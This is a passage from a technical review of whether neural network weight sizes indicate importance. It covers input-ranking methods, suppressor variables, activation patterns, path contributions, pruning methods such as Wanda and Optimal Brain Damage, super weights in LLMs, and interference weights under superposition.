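The first two terms add up to $|x|$, so the output rises as $x$ moves away from zero in either direction. The connection weights are 1 − 1 = 0 for $x$ and 0.5 for $z$. Garson's algorithm gives $x$ 80% and $z$ 20%, the same as for the first network, but this time it correctly ranks $x$ above $z$. Each method therefore gives $x$ the same score in a network that ignores $x$ as in one that depends mainly on it.

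### Simulations with known answers

In 2003 the journal *Ecological Modelling* published a comparison of eight methods for ranking inputs, but it used a real dataset in which the true importance of the inputs was unknown, so it couldn't show which method was right. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, instead simulated data from relationships they had chosen, so that they could compare each method's ranking with the true one. The average similarity was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Connection weights were the only method that consistently ranked every input correctly. The others identified only the first few important inputs or none. Garson's algorithm, the method ecologists used most, came last.

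Fischer (2015) reached the opposite conclusion in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, where Garson's algorithm did better than connection weights in every simulated sample. Fischer also argued that most earlier comparisons had the same methodological shortcomings. The small networks above suggest one way both results could be right. The signed method should do better when each input pushes the outcome in one direction, and Garson's when the relationships are U-shaped.

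Such simulations also test a method against each input's importance in the data, not its importance in the trained network. A method that correctly describes an imperfectly trained network could therefore still score badly.

Garson's algorithm and the connection weights method are both still in use. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* used connection weights to rank gene-expression variables, while noting that no method is considered a gold standard. *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* used Garson's algorithm to compare two electrical currents. The methods sometimes agree, as in *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, where connection weights and a modified Garson's algorithm gave the same ranking. Such agreement suggests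 that cancellation did not distort the ranking, but the ranking can still be wrong because both methods ignore which units are active.

The rankings can also change when someone retrains the network from different random starting weights. In *Evaluation of feature selection methods based on artificial neural network weights*, Luíza da Costa, Dias de Lima and Barbosa (2021) tested Garson's algorithm, the connection weights method and Yoon's method. The rankings were fairly stable on artificial data but much less so on real data. In *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, de Oña and Garrido (2014) proposed using a set of networks instead of one. On a survey of public transport passengers in Granada, this made the rankings from different methods similar.

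Unstable rankings can still be correct, because the retrained networks may rely on different inputs. Averaging over many networks gives a steadier picture of the data but can't explain what one network does.

### Inputs that remove noise

A large weight can also be there to cancel something in another input. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example from brain recordings. One channel picks up the signal of interest, $s$, together with a strong disturbance, $d$, such as the heartbeat. A second channel picks up only the heartbeat:

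$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

The best linear model is $\hat s=x_1-x_2$, with weights of 1 and −1. The second channel carries no information about the signal, but its weight is as large as the first channel's because subtracting it removes the heartbeat. Statisticians call such an input a *suppressor variable*. The unit $h_2$ in the first small network works the same way, since it contains no $z$ but removes $x$ from the output.

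In practice two inputs usually share only part of their noise. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, derive the best weights for a case in which only $x_1$ is related to the target. If the noise in the two inputs has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the ratio of the weights is

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

The suppressor's weight is zero if the noise is uncorrelated, and otherwise it grows without limit as $s_2$ shrinks. In an example from the 2013 paper, the noise correlation is about −0.77 and $s_1$ is about 2.6 times $s_2$, so the uninformative input gets twice the weight of the informative one. Alone, the informative input has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct class, and the uninformative one has 0.04. Combining them raises the correlation to 0.92.

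The suppressor's weight is large partly because its scale is small. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its input gives about 1.8 for the informative input and 0.8 for the suppressor. This order is more sensible, but the suppressor's score is still far from zero.

Whether a suppressor "matters" depends on the question. The model needs it to predict well. In the heartbeat example, setting $x_2$ to zero changes the output from $s$ to $s+d$ and makes the predictions worse. But the output doesn't depend on the heartbeat itself, because a stronger heartbeat raises both inputs by the same amount and the increases cancel.

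However, $x_2$ is informative when combined with $x_1$. If $x_1$ is 5, learning that $x_2$ is 4 reveals that the signal is 1. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes this as a conditional dependence, meaning that the suppressor is unrelated to the target on its own but related to it once the other input is known.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that an input should count as important only if it is statistically related to the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* turns this into a test for attribution methods. A method passes if it gives nonzero scores only to such inputs. Gradients, Shapley values and many other popular methods fail. Checks that remove an input and measure the drop in performance also fail, because removing a suppressor makes performance worse even though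 the suppressor is statistically unrelated to the target.

The nonzero score would seriously mislead a scientist who wants to find out which brain regions carry a signal. It is still the right answer for someone studying the model, because removing the input does harm the model's performance.

The same ambiguity affects checks for discrimination. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need age as an input to correct the blood pressure reading. A hiring model may likewise have a large weight on sex because that weight removes the influence of sex from another input. Suppose a test score equals ability plus an offset that differs between men and women. A model that subtracts the offset depends only on ability, and deleting sex from its inputs would make its output depend on sex. An ablation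 shows that the model uses sex, but someone also has to check how the output varies with sex across real applicants to learn what effect this has.

### Activation patterns in place of weights

The remedy in the 2013 paper is to replace the weights with *activation patterns*. The term comes from neuroscience, and the patterns describe inputs rather than hidden units. For a linear model with one output $\hat s$, the pattern value of input $i$ is

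$$a_i=\frac{\text{Cov}(x_i,\hat s)}{\text{Var}(\hat s)}$$

An input's pattern value measures how strongly the model's output shows up in that input. In the heartbeat example, the output $\hat s$ equals the signal $s$. If the signal and the heartbeat are independent, the pattern is (1, 0), while the weights are (1, −1).

Haufe and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 measurements from 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners of the grid, and a much stronger disturbance appeared in the upper left and upper right. They trained three versions of a linear classifier on each dataset. The correlation with the true location of the signal was between 0.44 and 0.76 for the weights and between 0.96 and 0.99 for the patterns. The classifiers put large weights on the upper right corner, where there was no signal. Penalties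 that kept the weights small, or set many of them to zero, improved the correlation but didn't remove this error.

However, if the model extracts the signal badly, leftover noise shows up in the pattern. If two brain processes are correlated, the pattern for one also highlights channels that belong to the other. The formula applies only to linear models, but Haufe, Wilming and colleagues mention two extensions to nonlinear models, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, which pass their test under specific conditions.

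A more basic limit is that a pattern describes the data more than the model. For an ordinary least-squares model with one output, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each input and the target, which can be calculated without a model. In the simulation, this covariance located the signal about as well as the patterns did. A pattern can also assign a high value to an input that the model does not use, as the Shapley values did for body mass index. Patterns are therefore good for finding where a signal occurs but poor for predicting what an ablation will do.

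### Gross and net contributions along paths

Inside a network, the way to see whether contributions are cancelling is to measure them before adding them up. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, do this for every path from input to output. For a path $p$ that runs from input $x_i$ through units with activations $A_1,\dots,A_{L-1}$ to the output $y$, the contribution is

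$$C_p=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{L-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial A_2}{\partial A_1}\,\frac{\partial A_1}{\partial x_i}\;d\alpha$$

The product measures how a small change in the input passes from one unit to the next along this path alone. The integral adds up these effects as the input moves in a straight line from a baseline $\bar x$ (at $\alpha=0$) to its actual value (at $\alpha=1$). The contributions of all paths add up to the difference between the network's output at the actual input and its output at the baseline. The contribution of a single unit or connection (an *edge*) is the sum of the contributions of the paths through it.

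In the linear network at $x=z=1$, with a baseline of zero, $x$ contributes 6 through $h_1$ and −6 through $h_2$, and $z$ contributes 3. With ReLU, a path contributes only while its units are active. At $x=1$ and $z=-3$, for example, $h_1$ is off everywhere between the baseline and the input, so the only contribution is −6 through $h_2$. This contribution accounts for the output of −6, but the connection weights can't.

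Liu and colleagues call positive contributions excitatory and negative ones inhibitory, as in neuroscience. If $E$ is the sum of the positive contributions and $I$ the sum of the negative ones, then

$$\text{gross}=E-I,\qquad \text{net}=E+I,\qquad \text{cancellation}=\frac{\text{gross}}{|\text{net}|}$$

Cancellation is 1 if all the contributions have the same sign. For the whole linear network, $E$ is 9 and $I$ is −6, so the gross contribution is 15, the net contribution is 3 and the cancellation is 5. For $x$ alone, the gross contribution is 12 and the net contribution is zero.

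The main experiments used a network that recognises handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of 128 units each. One unit in the first hidden layer was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the logit for 3. Either many weak paths or a few strong ones that cancelled could have explained this. Across the unit's 16,384 paths through the next two layers, the positive and negative contributions each added up to a large total, and the two totals were almost equal in size. They were similar in size to the totals for logits on which the unit had a large net effect.

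The researchers had picked this unit because its activation and contribution were poorly correlated, so it might not have been typical. They therefore measured cancellation for all 128 units in the layer and every combination of image digit and output logit, which gave 12,400 cases with a nonzero gross contribution. They found roughly three times as much cancellation when they split a unit's effect into paths as when they split it only into its 128 outgoing edges. The distribution was nearly the same in networks trained from three different random starting points. Some units with small net effects had strong paths that cancelled, while others had only weak paths.

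Each edge's contribution is the sum of its paths' contributions, so splitting edges into paths can only raise the gross total or leave it unchanged. Some increase was therefore expected, but its size is informative. In a typical case, even a separate score for each edge hides about two thirds of the gross contribution.

The researchers also checked the path contributions with interventions. For the selected unit, they replaced the signal along all its positive paths with the signal from a black image, then did the same for its negative paths, and then for all its paths together. Across the 100 combinations of digit and logit, the changes in the logit closely matched $E$, $I$ and the net contribution. On images of 3, removing the whole unit hardly changes the logit for 3, but removing only its positive or only its negative paths changes it a lot, so a small effect from ablating a unit doesn't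 show that its individual connections have little effect.

When paths interact, a path's contribution may not match the effect of patching it. Liu and colleagues give the example $y=a+b-ab$, which equals 1 at $a=b=1$. Two paths lead through the product $ab$, one from each input, and each contributes −½. Patching either path alone removes the whole product, so the effect is −1. If the other path has already been patched, the effect is zero. The contribution is the average of these two effects.

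Cancellation also appeared in a model of the mouse retina fitted to recordings from 36 cells. The gross contribution was between 2.7 and 12.8 times the net, with a median of 6.2. The median depended on the baseline, and was 6.4 with a black screen and 8.2 with a grey one. In a vision transformer, paths through attention heads in two different layers often had positive and negative totals of similar size, so their net effect was small.

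Gross contributions depend on how a network computes its output as well as on what it computes. A network that calculates $3z$ directly has a gross contribution of 3 at $z=1$, compared with 15 for the version with two cancelling paths, although both give the same output for every input. The difference shows up only when someone edits the network. For instance, deleting the weight from $x$ to $h_2$ in the version with cancelling paths changes its function from $3z$ to $6x+3z$.

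The number of paths makes the method hard to apply to large models. In the digit network, fewer than 0.1% of the paths account for half the output, compared with close to 10% of the units in a layer. But the network has about 1.6 billion paths, so 0.1% is 1.6 million paths, while 10% of a layer is 13 units. Liu and colleagues developed a search that finds the strongest paths without listing every path. In 11 minutes, it found the top 100,000 of about $10^{28}$ paths in a 12-layer network. For GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, they estimate that storing the derivatives between one pair of layers would take 2.5 terabytes.

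## What happens when large or small weights are removed

Anyone who ranks weights by size to judge their importance is predicting that deleting a small weight will change the network less than deleting a large one. Researchers can test this by setting weights to zero and measuring the loss or accuracy. If they measure immediately, the damage shows what the deleted weights were doing in the trained network. If they retrain the network first, the damage shows only what the remaining weights couldn't learn to replace, so a weight that was important in the trained network can appear unimportant.

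### Deleting small weights and then retraining

Engineers prune networks to save memory and computation. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), Han, Tran and colleagues trained image classifiers, deleted every weight whose absolute value was below a threshold, retrained the remaining weights from their existing values, and repeated the deletion and retraining. This cut AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, while its error rate on ImageNet photographs stayed at 42.8%. VGG-16, a larger classifier, went from 138 million weights to 10.3 million, and its error rate fell from 31.5% to 31.3%.

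Much of this success came from retraining. Without retraining, Han and colleagues could delete only about half of AlexNet's weights before accuracy fell; with it, they could delete almost nine tenths. Roughly four in ten of the weights were therefore useful to the trained network, at least as a group, even though retraining the rest could make up for their removal.

Han and colleagues used size to rank the weights within a layer, but they used ablations to decide how far to prune each layer. They pruned each layer on its own to see how quickly accuracy fell, then gave the most sensitive layer, the first one, the lowest pruning threshold.

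Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights because setting a weight $\theta$ to zero moves it by $|\theta|$, and the shortest move would do the least damage if the loss rose equally steeply in every direction. *A Gradient Flow Framework For Analyzing Network Pruning* (2020) found that the weights magnitude pruning removed had also changed little during training, and that removing such weights would usually have little effect on the loss, as estimated from gradients.

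### Adding the input and the curvature

Size leaves out how strong a signal the weight multiplies, and how much the loss depends on the result. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, add the signal. Their method, Wanda, gives the weight from input $j$ to unit $i$ the score

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared values of input $j$ over a sample of text. Deleting this one weight changes the unit's weighted sum by $W_{ij}x_j$ at each token, so the square of the score is the total squared change.

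Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input activation, and it compares only weights that feed the same unit. The rescaling described earlier therefore doesn't change its ranking. Doubling an upstream unit's activation and halving its outgoing weights leaves their scores the same. Rescaling the receiving unit multiplies all its incoming weights by the same factor, which preserves their order.

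Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, start from the loss. If each weight changes by a small amount $\delta_i$, the loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L\approx\sum_i g_i\delta_i+\tfrac12\sum_i h_{ii}\delta_i^2+\tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j}h_{ij}\delta_i\delta_j$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for weight $i$. The second derivatives $h_{ii}$ measure curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends as one weight changes, and the $h_{ij}$ measure interactions between weights. Le Cun and colleagues drop the first sum because the gradient is zero once training is complete, and the last sum to keep the computation manageable. Deleting a weight means $\delta_i=-\theta_i$, which leaves the earlier score, $\tfrac12 h_{ii}\theta_i^2$. If every weight had the same curvature, this score would rank weights by size.

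A network with two hidden units shows how the three measures can disagree:

$$y=2\,\text{ReLU}(a\,x_1)+\text{ReLU}(b\,x_2),\qquad a=3,\quad b=1$$

On the input (1, 5) the output is 11. Suppose 11 is the correct answer and the loss is $\tfrac12(y-11)^2$. The curvature of the loss is $(2\times1)^2=4$ for $a$ and $5^2=25$ for $b$.

| Measure | Weight $a$ | Weight $b$ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
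| Size | 3 | 1 | $a$ |
| Size times input | 3 | 5 | $b$ |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 18 | 12.5 | $a$ |
| Measured rise in loss after deletion | 18 | 12.5 | $a$ |

Optimal Brain Damage is exact here because the loss is quadratic. Size times input gives the wrong order because the two weights feed units with different outgoing weights. Size gives the right order only by luck. If both outgoing weights were 1, deleting $a$ would cost 4.5 and deleting $b$ would still cost 12.5, so size times input would give the right order and size would not.

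Le Cun and colleagues compared their score with size on a network that recognised handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable weights. Deleting weights in order of size raised the error much more than deleting them in order of the new score. Random deletion was far worse than either, so size was still a useful guide, even before retraining. The score's predictions stayed accurate until about 800 weights were gone. Beyond that, they underestimated the increase in error because of interactions between weights and the larger sizes of the deleted weights.

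Choosing which weights to remove without considering their inputs does more harm in language models. Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights in every linear layer of several LLaMA models and, without retraining them, measured perplexity (lower is better).

| Model | Intact | Half deleted by size | Half deleted by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-13B | 5.09 | 20.21 | 6.15 |
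| LLaMA-65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to a few hidden-vector coordinates whose values are about 100 times larger than usual. A small weight on one of those coordinates can change the output more than a large weight on an ordinary one.

Neither Wanda nor Optimal Brain Damage accounts for interactions such as the cancelling paths of the previous section. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork trained a network with nine weights to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Ranking by size and Optimal Brain Damage selected different weights to delete, and retraining couldn't bring the error back to zero after either deletion. Their own method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses all the second derivatives and adjusts the other weights after each deletion. It selected a third weight, and the network still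 solved the problem perfectly after the deletion. When they trained the network from other starting points, the first two methods sometimes selected the right weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

### A better estimate of the damage may not help after retraining

Measures that predict the immediate damage well don't always pick the best weights to delete before retraining. In *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) compared weight size with several estimates of the change in loss, using a digit classifier and two classifiers of small colour photographs. The estimates are reliable only for small steps, so they deleted the weights in up to 140 rounds and recalculated the estimates each time. The best estimate then preserved the loss better than size did. But networks with lower loss after pruning didn't necessarily perform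 better after retraining.

Two studies of gradient-based scores fit this pattern. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) ranked feature maps, each the output of one filter in an image classifier, by the measured effect of removing them. Among the less computationally demanding substitutes it tested, a gradient-based score usually came closest to the measured ranking, though Optimal Brain Damage came closer in some comparisons. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) instead measured accuracy after retraining and found that it had almost no correlation with the gradient-based score of the removed parts (0.05, not statistically significant). Removing smaller weights was associated with higher accuracy, as people who prune by size expect.

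A weight's size can be a good guide to what to delete before retraining even if it is a poor measure of what the weight does now. The success of magnitude pruning is therefore only weak evidence that large weights matter most in a trained network. Tests without retraining, such as those on the LLaMA models, are more relevant to interpreting the network as it is.

### Large weights in image classifiers

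Pruning studies mostly test whether small weights can be removed. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) also tested removing large ones in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* They trained LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and Mini-ImageNet (100 classes), which have 60,000 images each. The "neurons" in the title are individual weights, so the results don't show the effect of removing a whole unit.

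In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues set one weight at a time to zero and ranked the weights by how much accuracy fell. They then compared the top tenth of this ranking with the top tenth by size. At most about 25% of the weights were in both, except in a LeNet trained on charts of futures prices, where the overlap was 42%. Chance alone would give 10%, so size was somewhat informative, but ranking by size still missed most of the weights with the largest measured effects.

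These overlaps may understate how well a weight's size indicates its importance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one weight from a large network changes accuracy so little that the result is close to noise. Accuracy on 6,000 test images can take only 6,001 values, so huge numbers of ResNet-18's more than ten million weights must tie. Noise and ties lower the overlap even if size is a good guide. The comparison is more reliable for the much smaller LeNet.

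To measure sensitivity in the second experiment, Chen and colleagues sorted the weights by size into ten equal groups and changed all the weights in one group at a time. For comparison, they made the same change to a random tenth of the weights. The table shows the damage to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Change | Largest tenth | Second tenth | Smallest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | 45.2 | 14.7 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
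| Subtract a constant | 38.4 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| Multiply | 74.4 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Divide | 79.3 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

The paper labels these figures as percentage-point drops in accuracy, but the ten groups and the random one add up to 100 in every row, so the figures are probably shares of the total damage. The comparison between groups holds either way. Multiplying or dividing changes large weights more than small ones, which exaggerates the difference between groups. Adding or subtracting a constant is a fairer test, and doing this to the largest tenth of weights caused five to seven times as much damage as doing it to the random tenth.

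Chen and colleagues got the opposite result in one case. When they subtracted a constant on Mini-ImageNet, three groups of small weights each scored 21.4, compared with 15.7 for the largest tenth. They don't treat this as an established effect, because it appeared only for particular datasets and operations and they had no estimate of the variation between runs.

In the third experiment, they deleted one group by holding its weights at zero, then retrained the rest for 20 passes through the data. Without the largest tenth, both ResNets stayed at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. The paper's abstract gives a much smaller loss, of 10 to 20%. Retraining restored the accuracy when any other tenth was deleted. Chen and colleagues then deleted narrower bands within the largest tenth. Deleting a band around the top 0.1% caused the lasting damage, and the ResNets recovered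 almost fully when other bands were deleted.

All but a small fraction of the large weights were therefore replaceable. Chen and colleagues suggest that the failure to recover may be partly due to lost capacity. The number of deleted weights can't fully explain it, because every tenth contains the same number of weights. Another possibility is that the largest weights were concentrated in a few small layers, which lost most of their connections.

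### Single weights that a language model needs

In language models, one weight can matter more than thousands of others. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that deleting a single weight from the roughly 7 billion in Llama-7B did more damage than deleting the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than the single one.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
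|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without the one "super weight" | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without the 7,000 largest others | 69.2% | 6.08 |

After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

Yu and colleagues found these weights by looking for unusually large activations. All the super weights they list are in $W_{\text{down}}$, the last matrix of an MLP. For token $i$, output $j$ of this matrix is

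$$Y_{ij}=\sum_k X_{ik}W_{jk}$$

If an input $X_{ik}$ and the weight $W_{jk}$ are both far larger than usual, their product dominates the sum, so $Y_{ij}\approx X_{ik}W_{jk}$. One run on one prompt is enough to find a layer where an input and an output both spike. The positions of the input and output spikes give $k$ and $j$, which identify the weight. Yu and colleagues then deleted that weight and repeated the search until the spikes had largely gone. Most models had three or fewer super weights, and none had more than six.

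Ranking weights by size misses super weights because a weight's contribution is its value times its input, and the ranking ignores the input. The position of super weights also matters, because they are usually in early layers and the residual stream carries the activation spike they cause, called a massive activation, to all later layers.

Losing the spike accounts for only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight but restored the spike by hand, average accuracy rose from 35% to about 50%, which recovered about 42% of the loss.

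Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletions in ten models. In five of them, they zeroed the published super weights. OLMo-1B's perplexity rose from 13.09 to 47,951, a factor of 3,663, and its accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to guessing. Perplexity also rose enormously in the other four models. However, OLMo-7B's accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, even though its perplexity rose by a factor of about 4,400.

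Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in the $W_{\text{down}}$ matrices of the other five models, with no measurable effect on perplexity or accuracy. The largest weights in one of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reached 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, so a lack of large weights does not explain this result.

The results from Subramanian and colleagues show that being the largest weight isn't enough to make a weight critical. The comparison within Llama-7B also supports this, and it keeps the model the same. Subramanian and colleagues further conclude that not all language models have super weights, but their experiment can't establish this because it chose weights by activation spikes in one set of models and by size in the other. The five unaffected models may have super weights that the size ranking missed.

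A single prompt could give a misleading set of spikes, so Subramanian and colleagues checked OLMo-1B on 1,000 passages. They found nine weight positions that produced the largest spikes in every passage. The next most consistent position did so in 63% of them.

### Conditions under which size is a usable guide

Regularisation, such as the L2 penalty described earlier, makes weight size more informative. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) trained small digit classifiers with different numbers of hidden units, using an L2 penalty, an L1 penalty (on absolute weights) or neither. They removed many combinations of units to estimate each unit's Shapley value for accuracy, then compared that value with the average absolute size of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights.

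Without a penalty on weight size, the size of a unit's weights had almost no correlation with its importance in networks of up to about 50 hidden units, roughly the minimum for good performance. The correlation rose as the networks became wider. With a penalty, especially L1, it was high at every width. Dixit and colleagues suggest that every unit contributes in a barely sufficient network, so weight size is a poor guide to importance, whereas in a wider network some units are redundant and a few come to dominate. A penalty strengthens this pattern by shrinking the weights of units that the network doesn't need. When they removed the 160 least important units from networks of 200, accuracy didn't fall in the networks trained with a penalty and fell slightly in the one trained without.

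A short calculation shows why a penalty has this effect. Suppose training minimises the loss plus $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\sum_i\theta_i^2$. At the minimum, the gradient of the loss must balance the penalty, so $g_i=-\mu\theta_i$. Substituting this and $\delta_i=-\theta_i$ into the earlier approximation, and again leaving out interactions, gives the rise in loss from deleting one weight:

$$\Delta L_i\approx\big(\mu+\tfrac12h_{ii}\big)\,\theta_i^2$$

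The penalty strength $\mu$ is the same for every weight, but the curvature $h_{ii}$ varies. If $\mu$ is large compared with the curvatures, ranking weights by size gives the correct order. If $\mu$ is small, the formula becomes the one used in Optimal Brain Damage, and a small weight with high curvature can matter more than a large one. The calculation assumes that training has reached a minimum, so it applies less well to a network whose training stopped early.

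Size also works better when the weights being compared share an input, because the input norm is then the same for all of them and Wanda ranks them in the same order as size does. Sun and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-7B by deleting the smaller half of the weights attached to each input, instead of the smaller half of each layer. Perplexity was 8.86 instead of 17.29. The change removed nearly three quarters of the perplexity increase caused by pruning, without using any information about the activations.

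Weight size is therefore most reliable for choosing many small weights to delete from a wide, regularised network, especially when the weights share an input or the network is retrained afterwards. It is much less reliable for identifying the few weights that are essential to a trained model, because their effect can depend on a rare, very large activation. Finding these weights requires running the model at least once, then deleting them to confirm that they matter.

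## Large connections between features that do nothing or do harm

Pruning experiments delete numbers that are stored in a model's file. Someone who wants to explain the model usually asks about connections that the file doesn't contain, such as how strongly a feature for Chinese text raises the logit of a Chinese character. The feature writes to the residual stream and the logit reads from it, so the strength of the connection comes from multiplying the matrices between them. The result is a *virtual weight*. If feature $s$ adds the vector $d_s$ to the stream when its activation is 1, and part $t$ reads the stream by taking a dot product with the vector $e_t$, the virtual weight is

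$$V_{st}=e_t\cdot d_s$$

In a model without normalisation, the virtual weight between two features is the same for every input. Some of the largest virtual weights connect features that are never active together, so ranking connections by weight can mislead about which ones matter.

### Five features in two dimensions

A vector of 1,000 numbers has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, and a model may need many more features than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the problem with small networks that squeeze a list of feature values $x$ into fewer dimensions and then try to rebuild it:

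$$x'=\text{ReLU}(W^TWx+b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that stores one feature, and the entries of $W^TW$ are the virtual weights from features to outputs. When the features were active most of the time, the networks stored only as many features as they had dimensions and dropped the less important ones. When each feature was usually zero, the networks stored extra features in directions that weren't at right angles to each other. Elhage and colleagues call this *superposition*.

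One arrangement that such networks learn is a regular pentagon, which stores five features in two dimensions. Suppose the five directions have length 1.203 and every bias is −0.447. The virtual weight from each feature is then 1.447 to its own output, 0.447 to the output of each neighbouring feature and −1.171 to the output of each of the two features on the far side. Since the network is supposed to rebuild its input, only the five connections from features to their own outputs are wanted. The other 20 are unavoidable side effects, because all 25 virtual weights are computed from ten stored numbers, two for each direction, and no choice of those numbers makes the five wanted connections equal and nonzero and the other 20 zero.

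| Features active at 1 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the output is perfect because the bias cancels the 0.447 and ReLU removes the negative values. When features 1 and 3 are both active, the network loses both and outputs some of feature 2, which isn't in the input.

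The weight of −1.171 from feature 1 to output 3 is 81% as large as the wanted weights, but it is either irrelevant or harmful, depending on the data. If features 1 and 3 never occur together, the weight has no effect, because output 3 would be zero without it. If they do occur together, deleting the weight would restore output 3 to its correct value of 1. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how the unwanted entries of $W^TW$ grow with compression, from minimal when few features share dimensions to substantial when many do.

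### Two definitions of interference

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the unwanted connections *interference weights* and consider two ways to define them. The first compares each virtual weight with the value it would have if the features didn't have to share dimensions, and treats the difference as interference. The second deletes the virtual weight and counts it as interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

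Olah and colleagues' first toy model stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. They trained two copies from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. The two kinds were fairly easy to tell apart in this model, but they were harder to separate in an earlier study of a small language model. There, the real and interference weights of a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues reproduced the overlap by training a network to imitate a more complicated set of connections, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. When the sizes overlap like this, no size cut-off can keep all the real weights and remove all the interference.

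Olah and colleagues also compared size with substitutes for measuring the loss that take less computation, such as how often a connection is in use and how much it contributes on average. The substitutes looked much more promising when judged by how much of the useful effect on the loss they captured than by how many real weights they found. Olah and colleagues call the note very preliminary and have low confidence in all of it.

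### Weighting a connection by its use

The interpretability group at the AI company Anthropic had already run into this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. Many virtual weights between its features went unused over millions of tokens because the two features were never active together, according to Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The group's response was to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how much its two ends are active together. *Expected residual attribution* (ERA) is the average amount that feature $s$ contributes to feature $t$, counting only tokens on which $t$ is active. The target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens on which $t$ is strongly active. With $a_s$ and $a_t$ for the two activations,

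$$\text{ERA}_{st}=V_{st}\,\mathbb{E}\big[a_s\mathbf 1(a_t>0)\big],\qquad \text{TWERA}_{st}=V_{st}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

Suppose feature $t$ is active on 1% of tokens, always with an activation of 1. One source feature has a virtual weight of 5 to $t$ but is never active when $t$ is. Another has a virtual weight of 0.5 and an activation of 2 whenever $t$ is active. The first connection scores zero on both ERA and TWERA, while the second scores 0.01 on ERA and 1 on TWERA.

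Both measures miss connections that keep a feature off. If a virtual weight of −3 holds $t$ at zero whenever $s$ is active, the two features are never active together, so the connection scores zero even though deleting it could switch $t$ on. TWERA can also overrate connections, giving high scores to some extremely small virtual weights because the features they connect are so often active together.

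### Effectiveness and helpfulness

To measure what individual connections do, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation. They also trained a 4,096-feature *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses features to predict an MLP's output from its input. They then multiplied out the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits, including those that run through the attention heads.

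The expansion produced about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters. For example, the direct connections from the 5,120 input tokens and positions to the 4,096 logits make up 21 million virtual weights. These are all dot products between just 9,216 vectors of 256 numbers each.

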